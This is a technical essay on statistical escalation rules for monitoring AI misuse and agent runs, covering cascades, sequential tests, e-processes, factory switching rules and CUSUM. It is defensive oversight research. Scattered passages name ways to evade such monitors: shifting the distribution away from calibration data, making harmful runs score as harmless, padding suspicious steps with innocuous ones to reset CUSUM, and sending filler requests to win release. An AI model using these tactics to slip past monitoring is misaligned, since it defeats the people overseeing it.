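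The gain seems to have come largely from sending the right kinds of text to the expert. At a 20% budget, uncertainty-based routing sent 35% of the tool-use cases to the expert, although the expert improved on the probe least in that dataset. The new method sent only 7.5% of them and used more of its calls on harmful conversations, where the expert helped most. But within the harmful conversations and the medical dialogues, the cases selected by uncertainty-based routing had slightly higher delegation values on average than those the new method selected. A simple rule based on topic might therefore capture some of the same benefit.

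The advantage was larger when the expert was worse than the probe overall. In that case, the new method gained 4.4 points in AUROC and 6.6 in accuracy at the 35% budget. Even this weak expert was right about some cases that the probe got wrong, and the second probe could find enough of them to be useful. The system never called the expert on more than about 35% of cases, however large the budget. Uncertainty-based routing used all of an 80% budget and did worse.

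A fixed quota is especially harmful if the expert's score replaces the probe's. At a quota of 100%, every final score comes from the expert, so even perfect knowledge of which cases to send first cannot help. Averaging the two scores reduces the harm, but the operator still pays for every useless call.

Guaranteeing accuracy required calling the expert more often. Pona and colleagues asked for at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence, and compared their procedure with simply choosing a threshold that had reached 80% on the calibration data. The simple method fell below 80% on new data in 43.6% of trials, compared with 5.6% for theirs. But their procedure called the expert on 45% of cases instead of 21%, and in about a third of trials it could not certify any threshold.

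Expected benefit is the right principle for choosing when to call a stronger check, but this version would need changes before an operator could use it to screen for misuse. The delegation value gives the same weight to an improvement on a harmless case as on a harmful one. That is reasonable for test sets split evenly between the two, but on a service where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the second probe would learn mostly about the expert's effect on harmless exchanges. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms would have to build that ratio into the value the probe predicts. The reported gains are also measured against escalating exchanges from the middle of the ranking, which would be a poor choice on such a service. Nobody has yet shown that the method beats escalating the most suspicious exchanges when harm is rare.

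The guarantees hold only if new exchanges come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Attackers can break that assumption, and Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did little to reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor. An attacker who found a kind of request for which the second probe predicted no benefit would have to get past only the first probe.

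## Sequential tests that add up evidence over time

A cascade uses a few checks to reach a decision about each exchange. An agent run can have dozens or hundreds of steps, and the operator may have only a weak check for each one. Several flags on the same run may be strong evidence of a problem even though each flag alone is weak evidence, so the operator needs a rule for combining results as they arrive.

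Suppose a check flags 30% of the steps in bad runs, in which the agent is doing something harmful, and 5% of the steps in good ones. Suppose also that within each kind of run, the result at one step does not predict the result at another. The simplest rule is to stop the run at the first flag. A good run of n steps then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of a false alarm:

| Steps in the run | Good runs stopped |
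|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm here, just as it does over ten years of mammograms. The operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% per step, or one in 5,000, to stop only 1% of good 50-step runs under this rule. With a threshold that strict, the check would probably miss most of the harmful steps it now catches.

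### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed a better rule for industrial quality control and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that the run is bad and that it is good. Each result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total:

total after n steps = sum of log [P(result | bad run) / P(result | good run)]

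The operator sets an upper and a lower boundary for the total. If the total reaches the upper boundary, the operator judges the run bad and stops it. If it falls to the lower one, the operator clears the run and stops checking. If it is between the two, the operator checks another step.

The boundaries come from the error rates that the operator is willing to accept. If α is the false alarm rate and β is the share of bad runs missed, then approximately:

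upper boundary = log [(1 − β) / α]

lower boundary = log [β / (1 − α)]

The false alarm rate α cannot exceed (1 − β) / B, where B is the likelihood ratio at the upper boundary. Every sequence of results that ends at that boundary is at least B times as probable in a bad run as in a good one. The probabilities of these sequences add up to 1 − β for bad runs and α for good runs, so 1 − β is at least B times α. The same argument works for the lower boundary. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, shows that these bounds are exact only when the total always lands on a boundary. Usually the total goes past the boundary, which makes the bounds somewhat cautious.

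### A worked agent run

A flag from the check described above adds log (0.30 / 0.05), or 1.79, to the total. A clear step adds log (0.70 / 0.95), or −0.31. If the operator accepts 1% false alarms and 5% misses, the boundaries are 4.55 and −2.99.

The operator stops the run after three flags in a row, which bring the total to 5.38. Two in a row bring it to only 3.58, which is not enough to stop the run. The operator clears the run after ten clear steps in a row, which bring the total to −3.05. When flags and clear steps are mixed, the operator stops the run after three flags in the first five steps, four in the first twelve or five in the first nineteen. A single early flag raises the number of clear steps needed to clear the run from ten to 16.

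An exact calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 0.5% and a miss rate of about 4.6%, both below their targets because the total jumps past the boundaries. The test takes about 15 steps on average, whether the run is good or bad. An operator who checked a fixed number of steps before deciding would need 33 to meet the same targets, and would stop the run if at least six were flagged.

If one run in 1,000 is bad, only about 15% of the runs that the test stops are bad. That is still well above the 4.8% needed to justify acting when a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The operator could also set the boundaries by assigning a loss to each observation and each error. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, the best rule is then to continue while the probability that the run is bad lies between two fixed values. This is the same test, with boundaries that depend on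 the base rate.

### The optimality theorem and its conditions

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The result is surprisingly strong because one might expect some other test to finish sooner on good runs by taking longer on bad ones.

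Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports that in many cases a sequential test needs at most half as many observations as a test with a fixed number of them, which is consistent with the 15 steps against 33 in the example. For a measurement that accumulates continuously, with equal error rates, the amount of data the sequential test needs approaches a quarter of what the fixed test needs as the error rates approach zero.

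The theorem assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis, and that both hypotheses are fully specified. Agent runs can easily violate both assumptions.

Suppose an agent analyses a malware sample for a legitimate client, and the sample stays in view from step to step. After one flag, the next step might then have a 50% chance of being flagged too. The chance that a good run opens with three flags in a row would rise from 0.0125% to 1.25%, which alone exceeds the 1% false alarm target for the entire run. The boundaries can still limit errors, but only if the operator calculates the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence instead of adding 1.79 for every flag.

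Runs may also fit neither hypothesis. If harmless security work trips the check on 15% of steps, the total barely rises or falls on average. The test would then take around 30 steps on average and stop more than a third of these harmless runs. When the flag rate lies between the two that the operator specified, the test can take longer on average than a fixed-length test, though statisticians have since designed versions that limit this problem. Catching a run that turns bad midway requires a different rule, since Wald's test may already have cleared it.

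### Adding evidence without loosening the check

Wald's test never makes a later check more sensitive. The check at step 20 has the same threshold whether the previous 19 steps were all clear or included three flags, and a flag adds the same 1.79 to the total. The earlier results affect only that total, and therefore how much more evidence the operator needs before acting. People who argue for escalation by saying that suspicions should accumulate are often describing this test, which gives no reason to make later checks more sensitive.

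Loosening the check as well can ruin the test. Suppose the operator responds to a flag by lowering the check's threshold, so it flags 50% of steps in bad runs and 20% in good ones, but still adds 1.79 for each flag and subtracts 0.31 for each clear step. A good run's total would rise by about 0.11 per step on average. Given enough steps, the operator would stop nearly every good run that was flagged early and stayed under the looser check.

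The operator could correct the weights to 0.92 for a flag and −0.47 for a clear step, which would restore the error guarantee. But a bad run's total would then rise by only 0.22 per step on average, compared with 0.32 at the original threshold. In this example the looser check would take longer to catch bad runs, even though it flags more of their steps.

### Choosing the next check

In 1959, Herman Chernoff developed a theory in which early results affect the choice of the next test. His paper, reprinted as *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992), begins with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative, and who uses the results to design more informative ones. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains that Chernoff's experimenter chooses the kind of observation each time, whereas in Wald's setting it is fixed in advance.

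Chernoff's rule is to find the hypothesis that currently looks most likely, then choose the experiment that best separates it from the alternatives. With two hypotheses, this is the experiment with the largest expected log likelihood ratio in favour of the leading hypothesis, assuming that hypothesis is true. This expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how quickly evidence accumulates.

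Suppose the operator can run the per-step check at either of two thresholds. The strict threshold is the one from the worked example, and the loose threshold flags 95% of steps in bad runs and 70% in good runs.

| Setting | Flags in bad runs | Flags in good runs | Evidence per step if the run is bad | Evidence per step if the run is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
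| Loose | 95% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.32 |

*Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) defines the leading hypothesis as the one that makes the results so far most probable, whatever the base rate. If the first step is flagged, the leading hypothesis is that the run is bad, and Chernoff's rule selects the strict setting. If the first step is not flagged, the rule selects the loose setting. A warning therefore raises the next threshold, the opposite of what most people mean by escalating scrutiny.

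This is because good runs rarely produce flags at the strict setting, so a few flags can quickly establish that a run is bad. At the loose setting, bad runs rarely produce an unflagged step, so a few unflagged steps can quickly establish that a run is good. The cost-based argument for lowering a threshold after a flag still applies when the next check decides the case, while Chernoff's applies when the operator can keep gathering evidence. I chose the two settings to be mirror images, and with other numbers one setting could be better in both situations.

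The guarantee for Chernoff's rule is also weaker than the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) describes the aim as minimizing the expected number of observations plus a penalty for a wrong decision. As the penalty grows without limit, the relative difference between this sum under Chernoff's rule and the lowest possible sum shrinks to zero. A large penalty leads to a long series of observations, so the result guarantees little about a run that ends after ten steps.

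Chernoff's rule can also go wrong early, when very little evidence supports the leading hypothesis. Suppose an operator wants to distinguish harmless work, a cyberattack, and sabotage of the company's own code. A check that separates the first two well may be useless for detecting sabotage. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* deals with a related weakness by occasionally choosing a check at random, regardless of which hypothesis is leading. Naghshvar and Javidi instead begin with a phase that separates every pair of hypotheses, and use the rule only once one hypothesis has enough support.

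Checks also differ in cost. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) describes a line of work that extends Chernoff's rule to this case by comparing the information each check provides per unit of cost. On the invented service, the stronger check provides about 1.8 times as much evidence as the first check when an exchange is harmful (4.2 against 2.4), but it costs 100 times as much. By this measure, the operator should never use the stronger check and should run the first one repeatedly instead.

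Running the same classifier again on the same exchange adds no evidence, because it gives the same answer. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, points out that most of the theory assumes the experimenter can repeat an experiment independently, but in problems like medical diagnosis repetition is useless except to correct for measurement error. Screening a single exchange has the same limit, so more evidence has to come from a different check. In an agent run, every step brings new material, so repeating a check that takes little compute can be worthwhile.

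The same survey describes a simpler method, in which the experimenter chooses the next experiment after each result as if it were the last. Chernoff writes that this seems to work in many cases, but that people seldom compare it with the best procedure. Calculating when to call a stronger check in a cascade is a version of this method.

### A guarantee at every step

Wald's test ends when the total reaches either boundary. An operator may prefer never to clear a run and to keep watching until it ends, without knowing in advance when that will be. A statistical tool called an e-process allows this.

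This is easiest to see with the likelihood ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The ratio starts at 1. Each flag multiplies it by 6, and each clear step multiplies it by about 0.74. In a good run, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74, which equals 1 apart from rounding, so the ratio stays the same on average. A process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has this property is a test martingale. An e-process is a more general version that never exceeds a test martingale, and statisticians can use it to test a whole range of hypotheses, such as "the check flags at most 5% of steps".

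Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of such a process ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Stopping a run when its likelihood ratio reaches 100 therefore limits the false alarm rate to 1%, no matter how many steps the run has or how often the operator checks it.

A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. Fair bets keep the gambler's expected fortune at $1. If the chance of reaching $100 were above 1%, a plan to quit at that point would raise the expected fortune above $1.

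The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so this boundary is nearly the same as Wald's upper boundary of 4.55. Without a lower boundary, the operator would eventually stop every bad run that lasted long enough, whereas Wald's test permanently clears about 4.6% of them. But the operator also has to check every good run to its end.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice. The inequality is looser in this example, where three flags raise the ratio from 1 to 216, well past 100, and the true false alarm rate is about 0.6%.

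The guarantee depends on the assumed flag rates being accurate. If the check flags 10% of steps in good runs instead of the assumed 5%, the expected multiplier is 1.26, and the operator would eventually stop roughly one in eight good runs. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) objects to the common statement that Ville's inequality "authorizes" people to continue collecting data, since a theorem cannot authorize anything. The inequality does limit the probability that a good run's ratio ever reaches a given level. If a run's ratio peaked at 40 and then fell, a good run would have had at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching that peak.

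### E-valuator

Real checks rarely come with known flag rates, and their scores at successive steps are usually related. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, learn the likelihood ratios from past runs instead. Their method, first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, works with any verifier, meaning a check that scores each step of an agent's work for how likely the final answer is to be correct. It has three stages:

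1. The operator collects past runs with their verifier scores and a label for whether each run succeeded, and splits them into two sets.
2. On one set, a simple classifier for each step learns to predict success from all the scores up to that step.
3. On the other set, the operator calculates how high the resulting ratio rose in each successful run, and uses those peaks to choose a threshold.

If g is the classifier's estimated probability of success and π is the share of calibration runs that succeeded, the ratio at each step is:

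[(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

The second factor removes the base rate, leaving only the evidence from the scores. Because the classifier uses the whole sequence of scores, it can learn that a second low score adds little evidence when it repeats the first.

Calibrating on each run's peak is a simple way to handle repeated testing. A run triggers an alarm only if its highest ratio passes the threshold, so the operator only needs to control how often successful runs peak above it. The calculation treats each run as one observation, so the steps within a run don't need to be independent. It also accounts for the limited number of calibration runs. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, the method can raise an alarm only if the second set contains at least 116 successful runs for a 5% false alarm limit, or 765 for a 1% limit.

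They tested it on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. The three agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call external tools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six datasets. The results on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, show how the methods compare when the limit is 40%:

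| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the verifier's score ever drops below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratios with a threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The first row shows what can happen when an operator treats a raw score as an error rate and applies it at every step. Adjusting the scores to match observed success rates did not fix the problem. The learned ratios with Ville's threshold slightly exceeded the limit here and also exceeded it on some other datasets. This happened because Ville's inequality applies to exact likelihood ratios, and these were estimates.

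The savings in computing are less impressive. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping unpromising runs with E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy while using the same number of tokens. The other methods did worse than random skipping, needing more than 98% of the tokens to match E-valuator's accuracy. The best reported result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

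E-valuator detects runs that will end in a wrong answer, but Sadhuka and colleagues leave detecting harmful runs to future work. Failed runs are common and easy to label. The agent failed 43% of the time on those mathematics problems, so a few hundred past runs contain plenty of failures to learn from. But an operator looking for sabotage might have almost no real examples.

As with *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data. The limit on false alarms depends only on successful runs, or on harmless runs if an operator adapts the method to detect misuse, so an attacker who changes tactics does not invalidate it. But the attacker can make harmful runs score like harmless ones, and the method does not limit how many harmful runs it misses.

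### Comparison with a single threshold

Adding up evidence may not always be worth the trouble. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a much simpler rule that raises an alarm as soon as one score passes a fixed threshold. They calibrated the threshold on whole sequences, which keeps repeated testing from inflating the false-alarm rate, and tested both methods on mathematics problems and harmful conversations.

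The simple rule caught more harmful cases than E-valuator on FineHarm, a dataset of single-turn exchanges, but E-valuator caught more in multi-turn conversations between a model and people trying to make it misbehave. The simple rule raised its correct alarms earlier in both settings. A version of E-valuator that relied on Ville's threshold exceeded false alarm limits of both 5% and 10% on one of the two models that solved mathematics problems.

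These results are hard to reconcile with the HotpotQA table, where a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score caught fewer than half as many failed runs as E-valuator. The difference may come from the verifiers in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, which were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Combining several noisy scores should help most when each one is poor. If a good verifier rereads the whole run at every step, its latest score already combines the evidence, so adding up its scores could count the same suspicious action many times.

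The quality of the classifier mattered more than the choice of statistical rule. With a classifier trained to spot harm as the text appears, the methods caught nearly all the harmful cases in FineHarm, but with a general-purpose safety classifier they caught fewer than 80% of those in the multi-turn conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also show that an operator can calibrate the simple threshold to limit misses instead of false alarms, though setting a low limit on misses caused many false alarms.

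Short runs provide little evidence for sequential tests of any kind. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed two likelihood-ratio monitors on recorded four-step runs of tool-using agents. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack, but a monitor that raises false alarms in 6% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 48. Missed attacks are the greater worry, because in the worked example, where stopping a run takes three flags, only about 8% of bad runs would be stopped within four steps. For short runs, the paper recommends also restricting what the agent can access and verifying its actions as it runs.

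## Tightening inspection and returning to normal

A sequential test ends when the evidence is strong enough, so it doesn't determine how long a suspicion should affect later checks. Manufacturers faced this problem decades ago. A manufacturer that buys parts from the same supplier every week can't test them all, so it has to decide when one bad batch justifies stricter inspection of the next, and when to return to normal inspection.

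### The switching rules

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from each batch, or lot, and rejects the lot if the sample contains more than a set number of defective items. The purchaser first chooses an acceptable quality level, the highest average percentage of defective items considered satisfactory. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the best-known rules to work for the US Army and Navy in the 1940s, which led to the military standard MIL-STD-105 in 1950. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a slightly modified version in 1974.

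The table gives the rules from the 1989 edition of the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*. Every supplier starts on normal inspection.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to discontinued | Five lots in total fail during one spell of tightened inspection |
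| Discontinued to tightened | The supplier has taken corrective action |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails or gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |

The ISO version has the same counts for tightening, returning to normal and discontinuing, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. For reduced inspection, it instead requires a running score to reach 30. The latest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also rewards consistently good suppliers by having the inspector skip some lots at random.

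Tightened inspection usually means a lower threshold on the same test. In an example from ISO (1995), a guide to the standard, the inspector tests 315 items from each lot of 4,000. Normal inspection allows ten defective items, but tightened inspection allows only eight. Lot 4 fails, but nothing changes because the next four lots pass. Lots 10 and 12 both fail, so tightened inspection begins with lot 13. Lot 16 then fails with nine defective items, which normal inspection would have allowed, and the count of consecutive passes needed to return to normal inspection starts again. Lots 17 to 21 pass, so normal inspection resumes with lot 22.

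If normal inspection already tolerates only one defective item or none, the inspector keeps that limit and draws a larger sample.

### Why one failure is not enough

Even a supplier whose quality just meets the acceptable level will have some lots fail by chance. ISO calculates that 88% to 99% of such a supplier's lots pass normal inspection, depending mainly on sample size. According to the guide, the two-in-five rule is meant to tighten inspection fairly quickly when quality is poor, but rarely by mistake.

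It does this well. The table shows the average number of lots before inspection tightens, if lots fail independently of each other.

| Share of lots that fail | Tighten after one failure | Tighten after two in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (acceptable quality, large sample) | 67 lots | about 1,200 lots |
| 11.9% (acceptable quality, small sample) | 8 lots | 30 lots |
| 50% (poor quality) | 2 lots | 4 lots |

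Waiting for a second failure lets a poor supplier deliver about two more lots before inspection tightens, but it makes mistaken tightening far rarer when the test is accurate. Waiting helps much less when the sample is small, and an operator with a weak check should likewise expect much less benefit from it.

Some defects are too dangerous to wait for more evidence. ISO advises inspecting every item for defects that threaten safety, if the test doesn't destroy the item. A single such defect should cause the whole lot to fail and, if possible, stop production while someone investigates. A monitoring system could act on one confirmed case of help with a biological weapon but require two for spam.

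Two smaller rules also carry over to monitoring. The inspector applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so paint scratches do not lead to stricter brake tests. An operator could likewise keep a flag for cyber misuse from affecting checks for self-harm. The inspector also ignores resubmitted lots when counting failures. Similarly, a harmless user who rephrases a wrongly refused question three times may trigger four flags from one monitor error, which should not count as four independent warnings. But attackers also rephrase refused requests, so an operator who ignored every retry would lose some real evidence.

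### When inspection stops

The rule for discontinuing inspection limits how long a supplier can stay on tightened inspection. In the 1963 edition, the limit was ten lots without a return to normal inspection. In the 1989 edition, it is five failures.

The newer rule, which counts failures, leads to discontinuation much less often for good suppliers and almost as often for poor ones. If each lot has a 10% chance of failing tightened inspection, about 11% of spells of tightened inspection would end in discontinuation under the older rule, compared with about 1% under the newer one. If each lot has a 50% chance of failing, the figures are 89% and 85%.

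Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, pointed out that under the older rule, any supplier with a defect rate above zero will eventually reach the limit. How soon depends on the sample size. With an acceptable level of 1% and normal samples of 80 items, a supplier with exactly 1% defective items reaches the limit after 661 lots on average, and one with 2% after 25. With normal samples of about 13 items, the averages are 94 and 30 lots, so the rule distinguishes between the two suppliers much less well.

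Automatically closing accounts at such a limit would eventually shut out many harmless users, starting with the busiest. When a user reaches the limit, a person should therefore decide carefully what to do.

### Checking sooner after a near miss

Inspectors can also respond to a suspicious result by taking the next sample earlier. Factories plot measurements from a running process on control charts, which signal an alarm if a point falls outside set limits. The limits are usually three standard errors from the target, so a process that is working properly triggers a false alarm in 0.27% of samples. In *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988) studied charts on which the wait for the next sample is short if the last one gave some sign of a change, and long if it didn't.

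The gain can be large. Suppose one chart uses a sample every hour. A second chart has the same alarm limits, but its next sample comes 15 minutes after a point more than one standard error from the target, and about 81 minutes after any other point. While the process is on target, both charts average one sample an hour and one false alarm every 370 hours. The table shows how long each chart takes to detect a lasting shift.

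| Size of shift | Fixed interval | Variable interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 43.4 hours | 34.3 hours |
| 2 standard errors | 5.8 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 3 standard errors | 1.5 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 5 standard errors | 31 minutes | 38 minutes |

These times come from a formula by do Carmo, Infante and Mendes, which adds the wait for the first sample after the shift to the time taken by any further samples. After a shift of two standard errors, most points fall in the warning zone, and the average interval drops to 27 minutes. The variable chart is slower to detect very large shifts because almost any sample would reveal them, but the shift has probably begun during a long gap between samples.

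An operator who can check only one agent step in ten could use the same idea, checking the very next step after a score just below the threshold and waiting longer after a very low score. This wouldn't make any single check more likely to flag. But the equal false alarm rate applies to a process that stays on target. A harmless run full of malware analysis might score near the threshold all the time, so the operator would check every step and raise about ten times as many false alarms as they would by checking one step in ten.

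Frequent changes of interval are also a nuisance. In the example, the interval would change after about 43% of samples when the process is in good order. *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* reports that rules based on runs of points greatly reduce the number of changes and make the chart more efficient.

### Detecting a run that turns bad

An agent run can go wrong after many harmless steps, for example when the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions. Without its lower boundary, Wald's sequential probability ratio test can't clear such a run too early, but the harmless steps still leave its running total far below zero.

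In the earlier example, a flag adds 1.79 to the total and a clear step subtracts 0.31. After 40 clear steps, the total is about −12.2. If the run then turns bad, the total rises by 0.32 per step on average and takes about 52 bad steps to reach the upper boundary of 4.55. An agent that behaves well at first can therefore behave badly for longer before the total reaches that boundary.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

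new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + log likelihood ratio of the latest step)

Because the sum never falls below zero, it is still zero after the 40 clear steps. It then takes about 14 bad steps to reach 4.55.

CUSUM is faster, but its guarantee is weaker. Wald's test limits the probability of ever stopping a good run, while CUSUM gives only an average time between false alarms, here about 1,000 steps. The chance of a false alarm is about 5% in a good run of 50 steps and about 63% in one of 1,000 steps. Raising the boundary from 4.55 to 6.86 would make false alarms roughly ten times rarer, but catching a bad run would take about seven steps longer.

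CUSUM also lowers suspicion after clear steps. After one flag, six clear steps bring the sum back to zero, and after two flags in a row it takes twelve. An attacker who knew this could follow each suspicious step with six innocuous ones, so a monitor for long runs may also need a second count that falls more slowly.

### What an escalation rule must specify

These three methods have different purposes, but each one settles the same five things.

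| | Switching rules | Variable intervals | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two failures in five lots | A point in the warning zone | A flag |
| Strength | Tolerate eight defects instead of ten | Wait 15 minutes instead of 81 | Add 1.79 to the sum |
| Duration | At least five lots | One interval | Six clear steps after a single flag |
| Exit | Five passes in a row | A point close to the target | The sum returns to zero |
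| Cap | Discontinue after five failures | Never wait less than 15 minutes | Stop the run at 4.55 |

An instruction to "watch flagged users more closely" specifies only when closer monitoring starts, and only vaguely. The condition for returning to normal and the cap on how strict monitoring can get are the easiest parts to leave out, because their absence causes no trouble at first. But if an operator lowers the threshold after every flag and there is no cap, each flag makes the next more likely, until the check flags almost anything the user does.

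### A harmless heavy user

Suppose a developer sends the invented service 10,000 exchanges a year, all harmless. Normally, both checks wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges, or five of this developer's exchanges a year. After one such double flag, the operator moves the stronger check to its loose setting for everything the developer sends. This raises the check's false positive rate from 1% to 5%, so the chance of a double flag on a harmless exchange rises from 0.05% to 0.25%.

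The table compares four rules when errors are assumed to be independent. The second row covers the user's first year, and the last two rows are long-run averages.

| Rule | False alarms per 10,000 exchanges | Exchanges under heightened checks |
|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 5 | 0% |
| Escalate after one double flag, with no exit | 21 | 80% |
| Escalate after one, release after 200 exchanges without another | 7.3 | 11% |
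| Escalate after two within 500 exchanges, with the same release | 5.5 | 2% |

Without a rule for returning to normal checks, the user has a more than 99% chance of being put under heightened checks permanently within the year. Those checks would catch slightly more harm from a malicious user, but this user does no harm. Adding such a rule removes most of the extra false alarms, and requiring a second double flag removes most of the rest.

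The same exit can fail badly for another harmless user. Suppose the developer is a security professional, and the first check flags half of the developer's exchanges. Under heightened checks, 2.5% of all the developer's exchanges get a double flag. Each double flag restarts the count, so a streak of 200 exchanges without one takes about 6,300 exchanges on average, or more than seven months at this user's pace.

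ISO recognises this difficulty in factories, where the five lots have to pass the tightened test. It accepts this because a supplier who has shown signs of poor quality has lost the benefit of the doubt. The operator can be more lenient by still acting on the loose threshold but, when deciding on release, counting only the double flags that would have occurred at the strict one. The security professional would then need about 345 exchanges for release instead of 6,300. This requires no extra checks because the operator already has the scores.

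There is also less reason to be severe with users than with suppliers. The stated purpose of the ISO standard's 1999 edition is to induce suppliers to maintain quality through "economic and psychological pressure". A supplier who fails inspection can respond to that pressure by repairing a machine, but a security professional whose ordinary work looks suspicious has nothing to fix and may not know about the heightened checks.

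### Evidence for release

The factory rules count passed lots rather than elapsed time. An operator should be similarly wary of releasing a user just because the account has been quiet, since inactivity is little evidence of what the user will do next. There may still be practical reasons to let very old flags expire, particularly if the operator can no longer establish what caused them.

A clear result should count only to the extent that a malicious user would have been likely to trigger the check. Two hundred recipe requests are almost no evidence about whether someone is planning extortion, and an attacker could easily send them to get released from closer inspection. For a user flagged over ransomware, harmless exchanges about network security are better evidence because they resemble the ones in which harm would appear. An operator can account for this by adding up log-likelihood ratios,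 which give a recipe request a weight close to zero.

Finding the cause of the flag can be better evidence than any number of clear results. A later US standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, allows a return to normal inspection only when the supplier has corrected the cause of the defects and five lots in a row have passed. If an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page, the equivalent correction would be to remove the page from the agent's context and confirm that the agent has returned to its task.

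If a reviewer establishes that the flag was a mistake, the operator should return the user to normal inspection at once and stop counting that flag towards any later trigger. Requiring 200 clear exchanges would make the user disprove a suspicion the operator no longer has reason to hold. But if the reviewer merely finds no proof of harm, the flag may still have been right, so the user's later exchanges still matter.

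## How far a warning carries from one output to a user or agent run

Inspectors check a supplier's next lot more strictly after two failures because the same machines will probably produce it. A flag on an exchange is likewise some evidence about what the user will do next, but it is much weaker evidence about the user than about the exchange. An operator who gives it the same weight in judging both will suspect a great many harmless people.

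### One flag as evidence about a user

Suppose a bad user misuses the model in 5% of conversations and behaves like everyone else in the rest. Assume for now that each conversation is a single exchange. The first check in the running example catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, so it flags 9.25% of the bad user's conversations (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) and 5% of a harmless user's. One flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.85 as evidence that the user is bad, compared with 18 as evidence that the flagged exchange is misuse.

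If m is the share of conversations in which a bad user misuses the model, then:

ratio for the user = 1 + m × (ratio for the exchange − 1)

| Share of a bad user's conversations that are misuse | Ratio of a flag from the first check | Ratio of a flag from both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 18 |
| 5% | 1.85 | 86 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 343 |
| 100% | 18 | 1,710 |

The right-hand column optimistically assumes that the two checks are conditionally independent, but the gap between the columns is very large. On the invented service, 0.1% of exchanges are harmful, so users who misuse the model 5% of the time must account for 2% of traffic. If they are as active as everyone else, they make up 2% of users. A flag from the first check raises the probability that a user is one of them from 2% to 3.6%, while a flag from both checks raises it to 64%. An operator who wants to treat a warning about one output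 as evidence about the user should therefore usually wait for the stronger check to confirm it.

Even after a confirmed flag, only about 3% of the user's later conversations would be harmful, because bad users mostly behave normally. That rate is high enough to justify checking those conversations more closely, but below the 4.8% at which the operator in the running example would refuse them outright.

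### Flags and volume

The first check has a 95% chance of flagging a harmless user at least once in 60 conversations, and a 23% chance in five. A rule that reacts to any flag therefore largely targets heavy use.

To correct for this, the operator has to count the clear results too. Each one multiplies the odds that the user is bad by about 0.955 (90.75% divided by 95%). Four flags in ten conversations have a combined ratio of 1.85⁴ × 0.955⁶, or about 9. At higher volumes, the same four flags are weaker evidence and eventually count in the user's favour:

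| Conversations | Combined ratio of four flags | Chance that a harmless user gets four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 74% |

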